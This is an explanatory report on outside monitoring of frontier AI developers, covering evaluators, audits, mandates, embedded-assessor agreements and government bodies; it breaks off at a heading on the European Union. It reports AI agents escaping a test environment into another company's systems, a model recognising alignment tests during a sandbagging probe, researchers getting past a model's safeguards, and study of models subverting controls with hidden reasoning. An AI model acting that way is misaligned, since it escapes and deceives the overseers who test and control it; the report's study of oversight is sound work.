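# Outside monitoring of AI development and the case for caution before intervening

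## What it means to monitor AI development and to intervene in it

A developer is a company or state project that trains AI models. Outside monitoring of AI development is the work of monitoring bodies, organisations that gather and judge evidence about developers without belonging to them. Intervention, unlike monitoring, is meant to change the course of AI development. It can be as mild as a request for delay or as severe as an attack on a data centre.

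Monitoring and intervention both centre on frontier models, which are among the most capable at the time, whether released or not. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the best performance on a broad range of tests. It defines the frontier by capability rather than by computing power or spending, because capability is more directly connected to risk. As the best performance improves, an unchanged model can drop out of the category.

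### How a frontier model comes about, and where an outsider can look

Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the scientific assessment that grew out of the 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park. The developer first collects and cleans data. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process billions or trillions of examples, from which the model learns general patterns. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding answers that people prefer or that a program can check. Engineers then connect the model to other software, such as content filters and web browsing tools, deploy the system and keep updating it.

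The first users of a new AI system are often the developer's own staff. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how this internal deployment differs from a public release: employees may use versions without the refusals and filters that customers encounter, and the system may have permission to change company code or start new training runs. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected that developers would never release a growing number of their most capable systems. Anthropic partly did this in 2026. It disclosed a model called Mythos on 7 April but declined to release it, then released a version with stronger safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public on 9 June (InfoQ, 2026).

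The evidence available to an outside monitor changes a great deal during AI development. Before training, a monitor can inspect hardware. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that physical inspections of data centres can often substitute for verification technology that does not exist yet. During training, the evidence is data, records and checkpoints (saved copies of the unfinished model), most of it secret. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, has proposed that a third party review this material and report only its conclusion.

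Internal deployment is the hardest stage of AI development for outsiders to monitor, because it generates none of the user complaints, independent research and press coverage that follow a product's release. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators therefore cannot find out for themselves which systems exist. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) want developers to disclose what these models can do, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

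After release, anyone can test the product, but it keeps changing. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has outlined a schedule for repeating tests when a model overtakes the previous best during training or deployment, when the developer adds a significant feature, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw abilities out of the model. A single test just before release doesn't cover later updates, and it happens after the developer has already started using the model internally.

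### Five responses to one finding

Suppose a test shows that an unreleased model can break into computer networks. Five bodies might handle the finding, each with a different job.

- A testing organisation repeats the experiment and measures how often the model succeeds, against which defences and with how much human help. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or tends to do.
- An auditing firm reads the developer's safety policy, which promises that any model with this ability stays on isolated servers. It then examines logs and interviews staff to see whether that is so. An audit checks practices against a stated standard or the developer's own claims.
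- An international inspectorate looks at a treaty in which two states have promised not to train such models. Its task is verification: it checks whether each party is doing what it promised, and leaves aside whether the promise was wise.
- A regulator applies binding rules that hold for every developer. It may ask whether the company reported a serious incident on time (California's law SB 53 allows 15 days and New York's RAISE Act 72 hours, in Kwon and Casper's comparison) and seek a penalty if it did not.
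- A ministry orders the company not to release the model. This is an intervention.

In practice, people use these terms more loosely. Brundage and colleagues use "verification" for confirming any specific claim, such as how much computing power a company used, and "evaluation" for studying organisations as well as models. One body can also do several of these jobs. A regulator that blocks a release is intervening, and a testing organisation that publishes its result in the hope of delaying a release is too, though more mildly.

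The audit and the evaluation can also reach opposite conclusions and both be correct, because a developer can have a dangerous model with sound controls or a harmless model with none. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, distinguish model-level, system-level and governance-level audits. In the example, a model-level audit would cover the ability to break into networks, a system-level audit the isolation of the servers, and a governance-level audit the decision about who may use the model. Gomez and colleagues expect model-level findings to go out of date fastest, because people keep discovering new ways to prompt a model. The internal audit unit they propose would report to the company's board and might see more than any outsider, but it is not a monitoring body because it serves the developer.

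### The parts of a mandate

A monitoring body's mandate consists of what it may examine, demand, publish and order, and the contract, decree, statute or treaty that gives it those powers. The legal basis determines which developers can refuse monitoring. A contract binds only the developer that signed it, and only while it is in force, whereas a statute also binds developers that don't want to take part. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI asks for such a statute for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the testing body in the US Department of Commerce.

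A law's scope, meaning which models, risks and moments it covers, can depend heavily on one word. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts on AI in the United States and the European Union, and found that "deploy" could in most cases cover more than a public or commercial release. Kwon and Casper are less reassured. Under the federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in 2025, enforcement would begin only with external release, so it would not apply to the model in the example. The California and New York laws do address internal use, but they do not define the trigger word "extensively".

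How much of that scope a monitor can cover depends on its access to information. Gomez and colleagues list four kinds: structural (policies, organisation charts), procedural (internal reports, designs of controls), operational (staff interviews, incident records) and technical (logs, code, test results). Developers may grant one kind and withhold another. In November 2026 OpenAI admitted four organisations as embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that the company offered them model checkpoints, source code, training data and talks with the researchers responsible. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed free to talk to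 employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for such arrangements, which it expects to deepen.

A right to publish can also be partial. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi quotes the terms of Apollo Research, one of the four. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may tell readers when OpenAI has declined to confirm something, so they at least know that something is missing.

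Most mandates don't include the power to give orders. OpenAI's blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before the release of the most capable models, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards, and the developer would still decide whether to release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could go ahead without penalty, so an agency that missed it for lack of staff would lose the chance to give its advice before release. OpenAI would itself be subject to these evaluations, so its preference for an agency that can only advise is unsurprising, though a deadline also prevents an agency from blocking a release simply by delaying its evaluation.

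Anyone who can cut off a monitor's funding can usually end its work, so funding and dismissal belong together. Brundage and colleagues note that developers now have substantial influence over the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information. They call for disclosure of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry, and terms that stop a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also want research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Public money solves only part of this problem, because an agency depends on the legislature for its budget and its director depends on the official who can remove him or her.

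### Interventions from mild to severe

The scale below runs from acts that leave the developer free to decide to acts that destroy its means of working.

| Intervention | Who might do it | What its authors can take back |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a warning | A monitoring body, a researcher, an employee | They can correct an error, but not make readers forget a dangerous ability |
| Ask for delay | A government or monitoring body | Everything except the time lost |
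| Block a release | A government with legal authority | The order itself, within days; customers may have left |
| Halt training | A government, or the developer itself | Training can resume from a checkpoint, but rivals keep what they gained |
| Ban a kind of development | A legislature, or states by treaty | Repeal takes long, and teams may have dispersed or gone abroad |
| Sabotage | An intelligence service | The target can repair the damage; its suspicion lasts |
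| Attack | Armed forces | The owner can rebuild; the dead, and a war once begun, are beyond recall |

A government can withdraw an order more easily than it can undo the order's effects, as the US government's action against Anthropic in June 2026 illustrates. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later, the government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the bar covered the company's own foreign employees, and the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Because Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, it switched both models off for every customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig concluded that AI companies should now consider whether they need controls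 to identify their users.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had found several software flaws for them and, in one case, had written code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says that less capable models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic lost business because of the order, so its account deserves some skepticism. If it is accurate, the finding did not distinguish the two models that the government stopped from others that stayed on sale. Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but stops more harmless requests than before.

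Inaction can also be irreversible. When a developer publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can copy them, and Bengio and colleagues stress that nobody can recall the model afterwards. A government that waits for better evidence may be unable to control the copies by the time it acts.

### Why monitoring and intervening are separate powers

The ability to run a good test is separate from the authority to stop a company, and a person or agency may have only one of them. There are reasons to keep them separate. A developer has less reason to hide things from an adviser than from a body that can close its project, and testers would come under pressure to raise fewer alarms if every alarm halted a release. Regulators in other industries nonetheless have both powers. The US nuclear regulator keeps inspectors on site with live monitoring data, and drug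 companies must send trial plans and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing. Both agencies can also withhold permission.

If no one else can act on a finding, its effect depends on the developer's goodwill. This is sometimes enough. Brundage and colleagues cite safety problems that CAISI and the British institute found in tests before release and that developers then fixed. But they also describe the conflict of interest in a company that must judge its own product while racing to sell it. If the evaluator in the network example may neither publish its result nor give the developer orders, the result goes to the people with the most to lose from a delay, and they may keep using the model internally. Rival states have even less goodwill toward each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) treats verification as potentially crucial to reaching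 an agreement at all, because a state may refuse to limit its own AI development when it cannot trust others to do the same. Detecting a breach is then useful because the other side can respond to it.

Conversely, a body that can intervene in AI development but does not regularly monitor it tends to act after something has gone wrong. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November 2026 over what he called a loss of control in 80 incidents, ITPro reported. Any consequences a court imposes will come too late to prevent those incidents.

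Even when one body has the evidence and another has the authority, they must decide how much they need to know before acting. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma": policymakers who move early may impose useless or harmful measures, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Test results before release do not reliably predict risk in real use, and models have become more likely to tell a test from ordinary use, so a reassuring result can be false. An alarming result can also mislead, and an intervention may raise the risk it was meant to lower. After its eighteen days under export controls, Anthropic observed that governments have no agreed standard for when to act on a newly found way around a model's safeguards. Most other kinds of intervention lack an agreed standard too. Few people would demand as much proof for a warning as for an air strike, but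 it is unclear how much to require for measures in between, such as an order that a government can withdraw within weeks without being able to undo the lead a rival gained in the meantime.

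## Monitors admitted by agreement with the developer

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has no legal power to examine a developer. It can test a released model as any customer can, and METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in which the company took no part. METR needs the developer's consent to see an unreleased model or its training records. Its authority to do so comes entirely from its contract with the developer, which normally requires it to keep the developer's information confidential, so it can know much more than it is allowed to disclose.

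### Testing a model shortly before release

For several years, these contracts mostly covered tests of a nearly finished model. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), the company said it had given outside assessors early and final versions of its o3 model. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents it publishes alongside a new model. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR, one of the evaluators, had less time to test o3 than the earlier o1, and it warned that testing a model's abilities before release is not enough to manage risk.

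Evaluators gradually obtained better evidence. Since GPT-5, METR and Apollo Research have been able to read the model's reasoning traces, the text it produces while working towards an answer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives an example. Apollo wanted to know whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly in a test if it had a reason to, so it created a situation in which high scores might lead the developer to remove some of the model's abilities or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but the traces showed moderate or stronger signs that it recognised an alignment test in 52% of these samples, compared with none of the comparison samples. Without the traces, Apollo could not have known how far to trust the good result.

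OpenAI kept control over publication when METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version, the raw reasoning and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post. METR disclosed this requirement at the top of the post.

An evaluator in this position can also refuse to give a verdict. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo declined in February 2026 to provide any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A refusal cannot force a developer to do anything, but it stops the developer from citing the evaluator's approval.

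After the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left a test environment and entered another company's systems, OpenAI let two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigate on site. They had two days at first, and OpenAI later invited them back twice, for six days in all, Mother Jones reported. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. Six days can be enough to establish what happened in one incident, but learning how a company normally works would take longer.

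### The pledges of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a proposal to slow frontier AI development, and with it his company promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise for his company that day. Employee-level access has no fixed meaning, since an employee may be able to read most internal messages and talk to anyone, or may see only the files for one project.

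Within ten days, three groups had said what such access should involve. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter dated 18 September. They asked developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees, including candid one-on-one conversations and the systems, data and offices that senior staff use for comparable work. They made an exception for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. They wanted each developer to admit several organisations with different expertise and to let them disclose where they disagree. They also asked for protection from retaliation, because an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may soften an unflattering finding.

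*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation GovAI on 21 September, is more concerned with how long the work lasts. It recommends continuous assessment with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a clear route for raising concerns. It suggests first covering how the developer monitors its internal agents, what permissions and security controls apply to them, and whether its models are aligned. All three can change between releases, for instance when the developer gives its agents new permissions.

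OpenAI published its own list a day later, with four areas for outside assessors to examine and seven principles for their work. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that, under one of these principles, the company should have time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense when a finding would show readers how to defeat a safeguard, but when the finding is about management, such as staff ignoring alarms, it mainly protects the company.

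On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). The Accord is voluntary and has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). It gave companies a second promise to point to. The promises of 12 September were about the depth of access, but a developer could hire an auditor with quite narrow access and still say it had kept the Accord.

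### Anthropic admits METR

Anthropic was the first of the two to act, announcing on 15 October that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, since some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators are to examine this material on the public's behalf and share their evidence and conclusions.

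Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR may publish on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can ask for redactions only in certain categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that METR may publicly describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues who work on alignment.

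METR is so far the only evaluator with these rights. Anthropic has set up three tiers of evaluators. At the lowest, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need the company's permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and may publish without approval. The consulting firm Accenture is also an evaluator, and in October Anthropic was in early talks with Hugging Face. How much information an "independent evaluator" receives from Anthropic, and whether it needs permission to publish, therefore depends on its tier.

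Anthropic compares the METR arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors at the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the comparison counts against the company. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he points out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people with an employee's access have as many documents to read as an employee does, and he expects them to spend most of their time keeping up. He would judge the arrangement by whether Anthropic admits more evaluators as its models become more capable. A bank also cannot dismiss its examiners, whereas METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have it there.

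### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November 2026. Each of the four organisations has a separate agreement and a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | Extent | Main access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of training interventions, flagged behaviour |
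| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks from early December, with about eight more intended for early 2027 | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest with reinforcement learning; a second assessment under discussion | Samples of checkpoints, of the model's work during training and tests, and of monitoring records |
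| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Training runs, with findings to appear as the work proceeds | Internal models and systems, which it studies with its own software |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out common protocols for the four assessors, including a secure workspace on site, a procedure for disputes, disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. The details differ a great deal between assessors.

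Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes access to training, tests and internal deployment "with scoped rules of access". OpenAI and Apollo agree on the models, periods and questions in advance. Within those limits, OpenAI can still withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reported, but it cannot withhold or redact material solely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, and it must also go through the company to follow up on confidential information.

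Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has given the fullest public account of its terms with a developer. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce's staff may read raw reasoning and run some of their own tests on the models. They can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take a disagreement to OpenAI's executives or directly to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI also provides researchers who can explain the context of the tests.

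METR has more freedom within a smaller area. It may set its own priorities for the selected training run, devise experiments and change course as results come in. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is less than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. According to thezvi, METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, giving the Hugging Face attack as an example. In October, METR had written that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure, including the training code, comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. The second assessment would test whether OpenAI's monitoring tools catch misbehaviour, but in November the two sides had not yet agreed on its scope.

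Goodfire's work is harder to classify as monitoring. The company specialises in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and will help OpenAI find and fix unwanted behaviour during training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it will publish some of them. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work, and Mother Jones found Goodfire's terms the vaguest of the four. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a contractor that helps build a system can't easily judge it independently for the public.

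### The agreements against the pledge

The clearest evidence that OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge comes from Transluce, one of the four assessors, which states that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Evaluator Forum's letter in September in a personal capacity. Two months later Transluce accepted less than the minimum set out in the letter, presumably because it would otherwise have seen even less. Any mandate by contract has this weakness, because an evaluator can state the terms it would need but has little to bargain with beyond refusing to take part.

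Critics outside the programme make several more specific complaints. In a report by the US broadcaster NPR, which Boise State Public Radio republished, Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale objects to the missing access to internal messages and adds that outsiders need to interview employees, because employees know what an assessor has overlooked. Nathan Calvin, whom thezvi quotes, calls METR's scope extremely narrow. Mother Jones objects that OpenAI dictates different terms to each assessor and has the final say on much of what they investigate. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, as the article discloses.)

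None of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which thezvi regards as the primary job of an embedded evaluator. The programme therefore also lacks a full audit and consists only of evaluations. Transluce comes closest because it judges the company's tests, but a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results. The longer assessment intended for early 2027 would look at how test results inform decisions to release a model, which is much closer to what the critics want.

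OpenAI disputes that the access is shallow. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and to those most important for assessing its safety claims. In the same report on Boise State Public Radio, the company told NPR that assessors may ask to speak to employees who are not yet on the approved list, and that they can obtain official statements about what they have learned informally. It also says it developed the protocols with input from the assessors.

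Both accounts can be true. Checkpoints and training data are probably more useful than a year of office messages for questions such as whether one training run rewarded deception. An assessor who wants to know whether staff raised an alarm and managers overruled them would need the messages. OpenAI has given access suited to the questions it agreed to, but employee-level access would also let an assessor find questthat nobody had agreed on. Thezvi credits the company for voluntarily choosing credible partners and hopes the pilots will lead to the fuller access that Altman promised. But he notes that OpenAI linked the programme to the White House Accord and left out Altman's pledge. If the follow-up with Transluce has broader terms, that will support the kinder reading.

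### Who pays

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free use of them. Transluce and its staff also take no money for the pilot, though OpenAI pays for the computing power and supplies equipment and a workspace. These arrangements meet the most basic demand of the Evaluator Forum's signatories, that no reward should depend on what an evaluator finds. The signatories also want evaluators to have no other significant business with the developer. Anthropic says that its evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally.

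Operational dependence is the hardest of these to avoid. An organisation that exists to study unreleased models has little to do if developers stop admitting it, even if they never paid it anything. Commercial ties can also be less obvious than a fee. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but OpenAI's interest shows how close an assessor and a developer can become. Apollo has a milder tie to OpenAI. The two have published research together on training methods meant to prevent scheming, and Apollo will now assess whether OpenAI's training encourages subversion.

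Working without pay also limits how many people an evaluator can send, because someone else has to cover their salaries. Krell's objection to a team of six would apply even more to a smaller one. The AI Evaluator Forum letter therefore calls for funding mechanisms that assure evaluators of support even after an unflattering report. One such mechanism would be a pooled fund to which every developer contributed under a fixed formula. A board that no developer controls would hire the evaluators and assign them to companies. A developer that disliked a report could not stop paying the people who wrote it.

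If contributions to such a fund were voluntary, an offended developer could leave, and the remaining contributors might share an interest in mild findings. A pooled fund also would not improve evaluators' access. A company could still show them very little, however many the board assigned and however well they were paid.

### Who picks the people

OpenAI must approve every Transluce employee who joins the pilot, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Some screening seems reasonable because these employees will handle unreleased models. But a developer could use the same check to exclude a researcher who has criticised it. An assessor could reduce that risk by publishing each rejection and the general reason for it, much as Transluce already plans to do with refused requests for access.

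The developer's choice of which employees may talk probably matters more. Managers would not always put forward the people who know about a problem, and a nervous employee may not want the company to hear about the conversation beforehand. Anthropic's instruction to treat METR's staff as colleagues should remove much of this obstacle if employees believe they won't suffer for following it.

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers made that harder to believe. All three had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, was the company's technical contact for two of the outside investigators. According to thezvi, the stated reason was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration on safety. A company has an interest in enforcing rules about sharing information, because it can show outsiders its secrets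 only if it controls which ones they see. An employee who makes that decision alone puts the arrangement at risk.

The researchers say the terms announced in November make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalls that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating with OpenAI for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and he says nobody had a good answer. Korbak wrote on X that Altman's promise now looked like "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. The researchers have a grievance because the company dismissed them, but they also saw the negotiations from the inside.

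Whether the dismissals were fair depends on what the three shared and whether the investigators were already cleared to see it. thezvi expects staff to become more cautious with outside assessors whether or not OpenAI was justified. This seems right, because someone unsure what they may share will say less than the rules allow. A written list of what employees may discuss with assessors without asking first would protect employees and give the company a clear rule to enforce.

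### Who may publish

Evaluators have gained more freedom to publish since June 2026, when OpenAI could withhold approval of METR's whole post. Transluce has editorial control over its report, though OpenAI sees it in advance and may ask to redact intellectual property and "other non-public information". The second category is very broad because almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. The Evaluator Forum's signatories would allow redactions only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety. Anthropic's terms for METR are closer to this list.

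The agreement also forbids Transluce to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Members of the public cannot test those models themselves, so they will have neither their own evidence nor Transluce's. The complete, unredacted report does go to the Safety and Security Committee, which has a duty to oversee the company, but readers will have to trust that the committee responds.

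Apollo's project has a design that makes missing evidence easier to notice. It breaks its subject into four claims and assesses each one:

- Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors.
- Strong tests do not provoke such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

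Apollo will publish one report on the training claim and another on the other three. Both will set out its methods, conclusions and limitations, including any question it could not assess. If OpenAI withholds some of the records of internal use, Apollo can say that it was unable to judge the third claim, and its conclusion about training will still stand. A single overall verdict would make it much harder for readers to tell what the missing records had affected.

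A poor result on the fourth claim would also reduce confidence in a good result on the third. If a model can plan subversion without leaving reasoning that a monitor can read, the absence of known attempts during internal use is weak evidence that none took place. Apollo Research secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, which it calls "meta-transparency", so it can report this connection even where OpenAI removes the evidence behind it. All four claims concern subversion by models, so good results on all of them would not show whether OpenAI's staff follow the company's safety rules.

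## Monitors set up by governments

A government can set up a monitoring body without giving it any power over developers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test unreleased models with companies' permission, much as METR does. The European Union's AI Office can demand documents and access from companies, which risk large fines if they refuse. American states have begun to pass laws that impose duties on developers and to take developers to court. There are two competing designs for a US federal body, one in a bill before Congress and the other proposed by the head of Google DeepMind.

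### Testing by invitation

The British institute started in 2023 as a government taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November, at the time of the Bletchley Park summit. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its task without asking Parliament. They did so in February 2025, when they renamed it the AI Security Institute and directed it towards crime and national security, including weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. They also said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The change gave the institute no right to demand a model.

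CAISI has a similar history. The US Department of Commerce set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and it took on tasks from President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the department kept the institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it CAISI and told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, test for abilities that threaten national security, study foreign AI systems, and defend American interests against what the administration regards as burdensome foreign regulation. The last task fits poorly with the others because it makes the office that tests American developers their advocate abroad as well.

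The first two testing agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after release and provided for joint safety research. But a developer can decline to renew such an agreement. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes access as discretionary, covered by non-disclosure agreements and negotiated one release at a time. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Elham Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at the standards institute, have inside knowledge of government testing.

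A public tester still has advantages over a nonprofit. It can use classified intelligence about what attackers are trying to do, and it doesn't need donations. A developer may also hesitate to refuse a government that buys its products and controls its exports. However, a minister can redirect a public tester at short notice, and the tester's findings don't stop anything by themselves. OpenAI's proposed statute wouldn't change that for CAISI.

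### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced an AI task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on Sunday 4 October 2026, as CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported. Companies had signed the White House Accord days earlier. The task force's name follows Executive Order 14434 of 29 September, which directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in much of their official communication, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026).

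Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), leads the Force. Its three vice chairs come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members, and Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists David Sacks, the previous AI czar, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, as external participants.

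The Force has 120 days to report to the president on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of too much regulation. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement. Its reported charter also includes the question of whether the law should require developers to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around safeguards. According to STL.News, the Force will also look at how the government could respond better with its existing authority.

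At its first meeting, in mid-October, the Force adopted the charter and asked the president's science advisers to study three areas of risk. RedState's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), an article on a conservative news site, lists them as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and model control and accountability. Clayton said the members had also agreed on a procedure for ensuring that companies carry out the Accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that Trump's post announcing the Force did not mention its authority, and that no published document gave it a role in enforcing the Accord.

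The Force is therefore mainly a policy committee. It can recommend giving another body a mandate, but it has no known right to enter a developer's offices or read its records. Two Democratic members of Congress criticised it on these grounds. Lori Trahan said it lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce concrete protections. Clayton expects rules to develop through dialogue with industry and has mentioned the risk models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve worked out with financial firms. But he also told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. A committee with that brief could easily decide that reporting should stay voluntary.

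The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Unlike the Force, the department can investigate and prosecute. According to an analysis in National Law Review, the task force will coordinate criminal and civil cases, recommend priorities, keep investigations from interfering with each other and serve as the department's contact with Clayton's group. It will also take over the work of an earlier AI task force and write guidance on prosecutions and compliance. The founding memorandum focuses largely on protecting American technology from foreign states and criminals, but it also covers companies that break the law.

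The notification procedure could affect developers more than the stated aims. At the task force's request, prosecutors should notify it when they seek to open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle. The memorandum doesn't appear to require approval, but the lawyers writing in National Law Review expect notification to slow investigations and to give companies' lawyers another place to make their case.

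### What the European Union can demand

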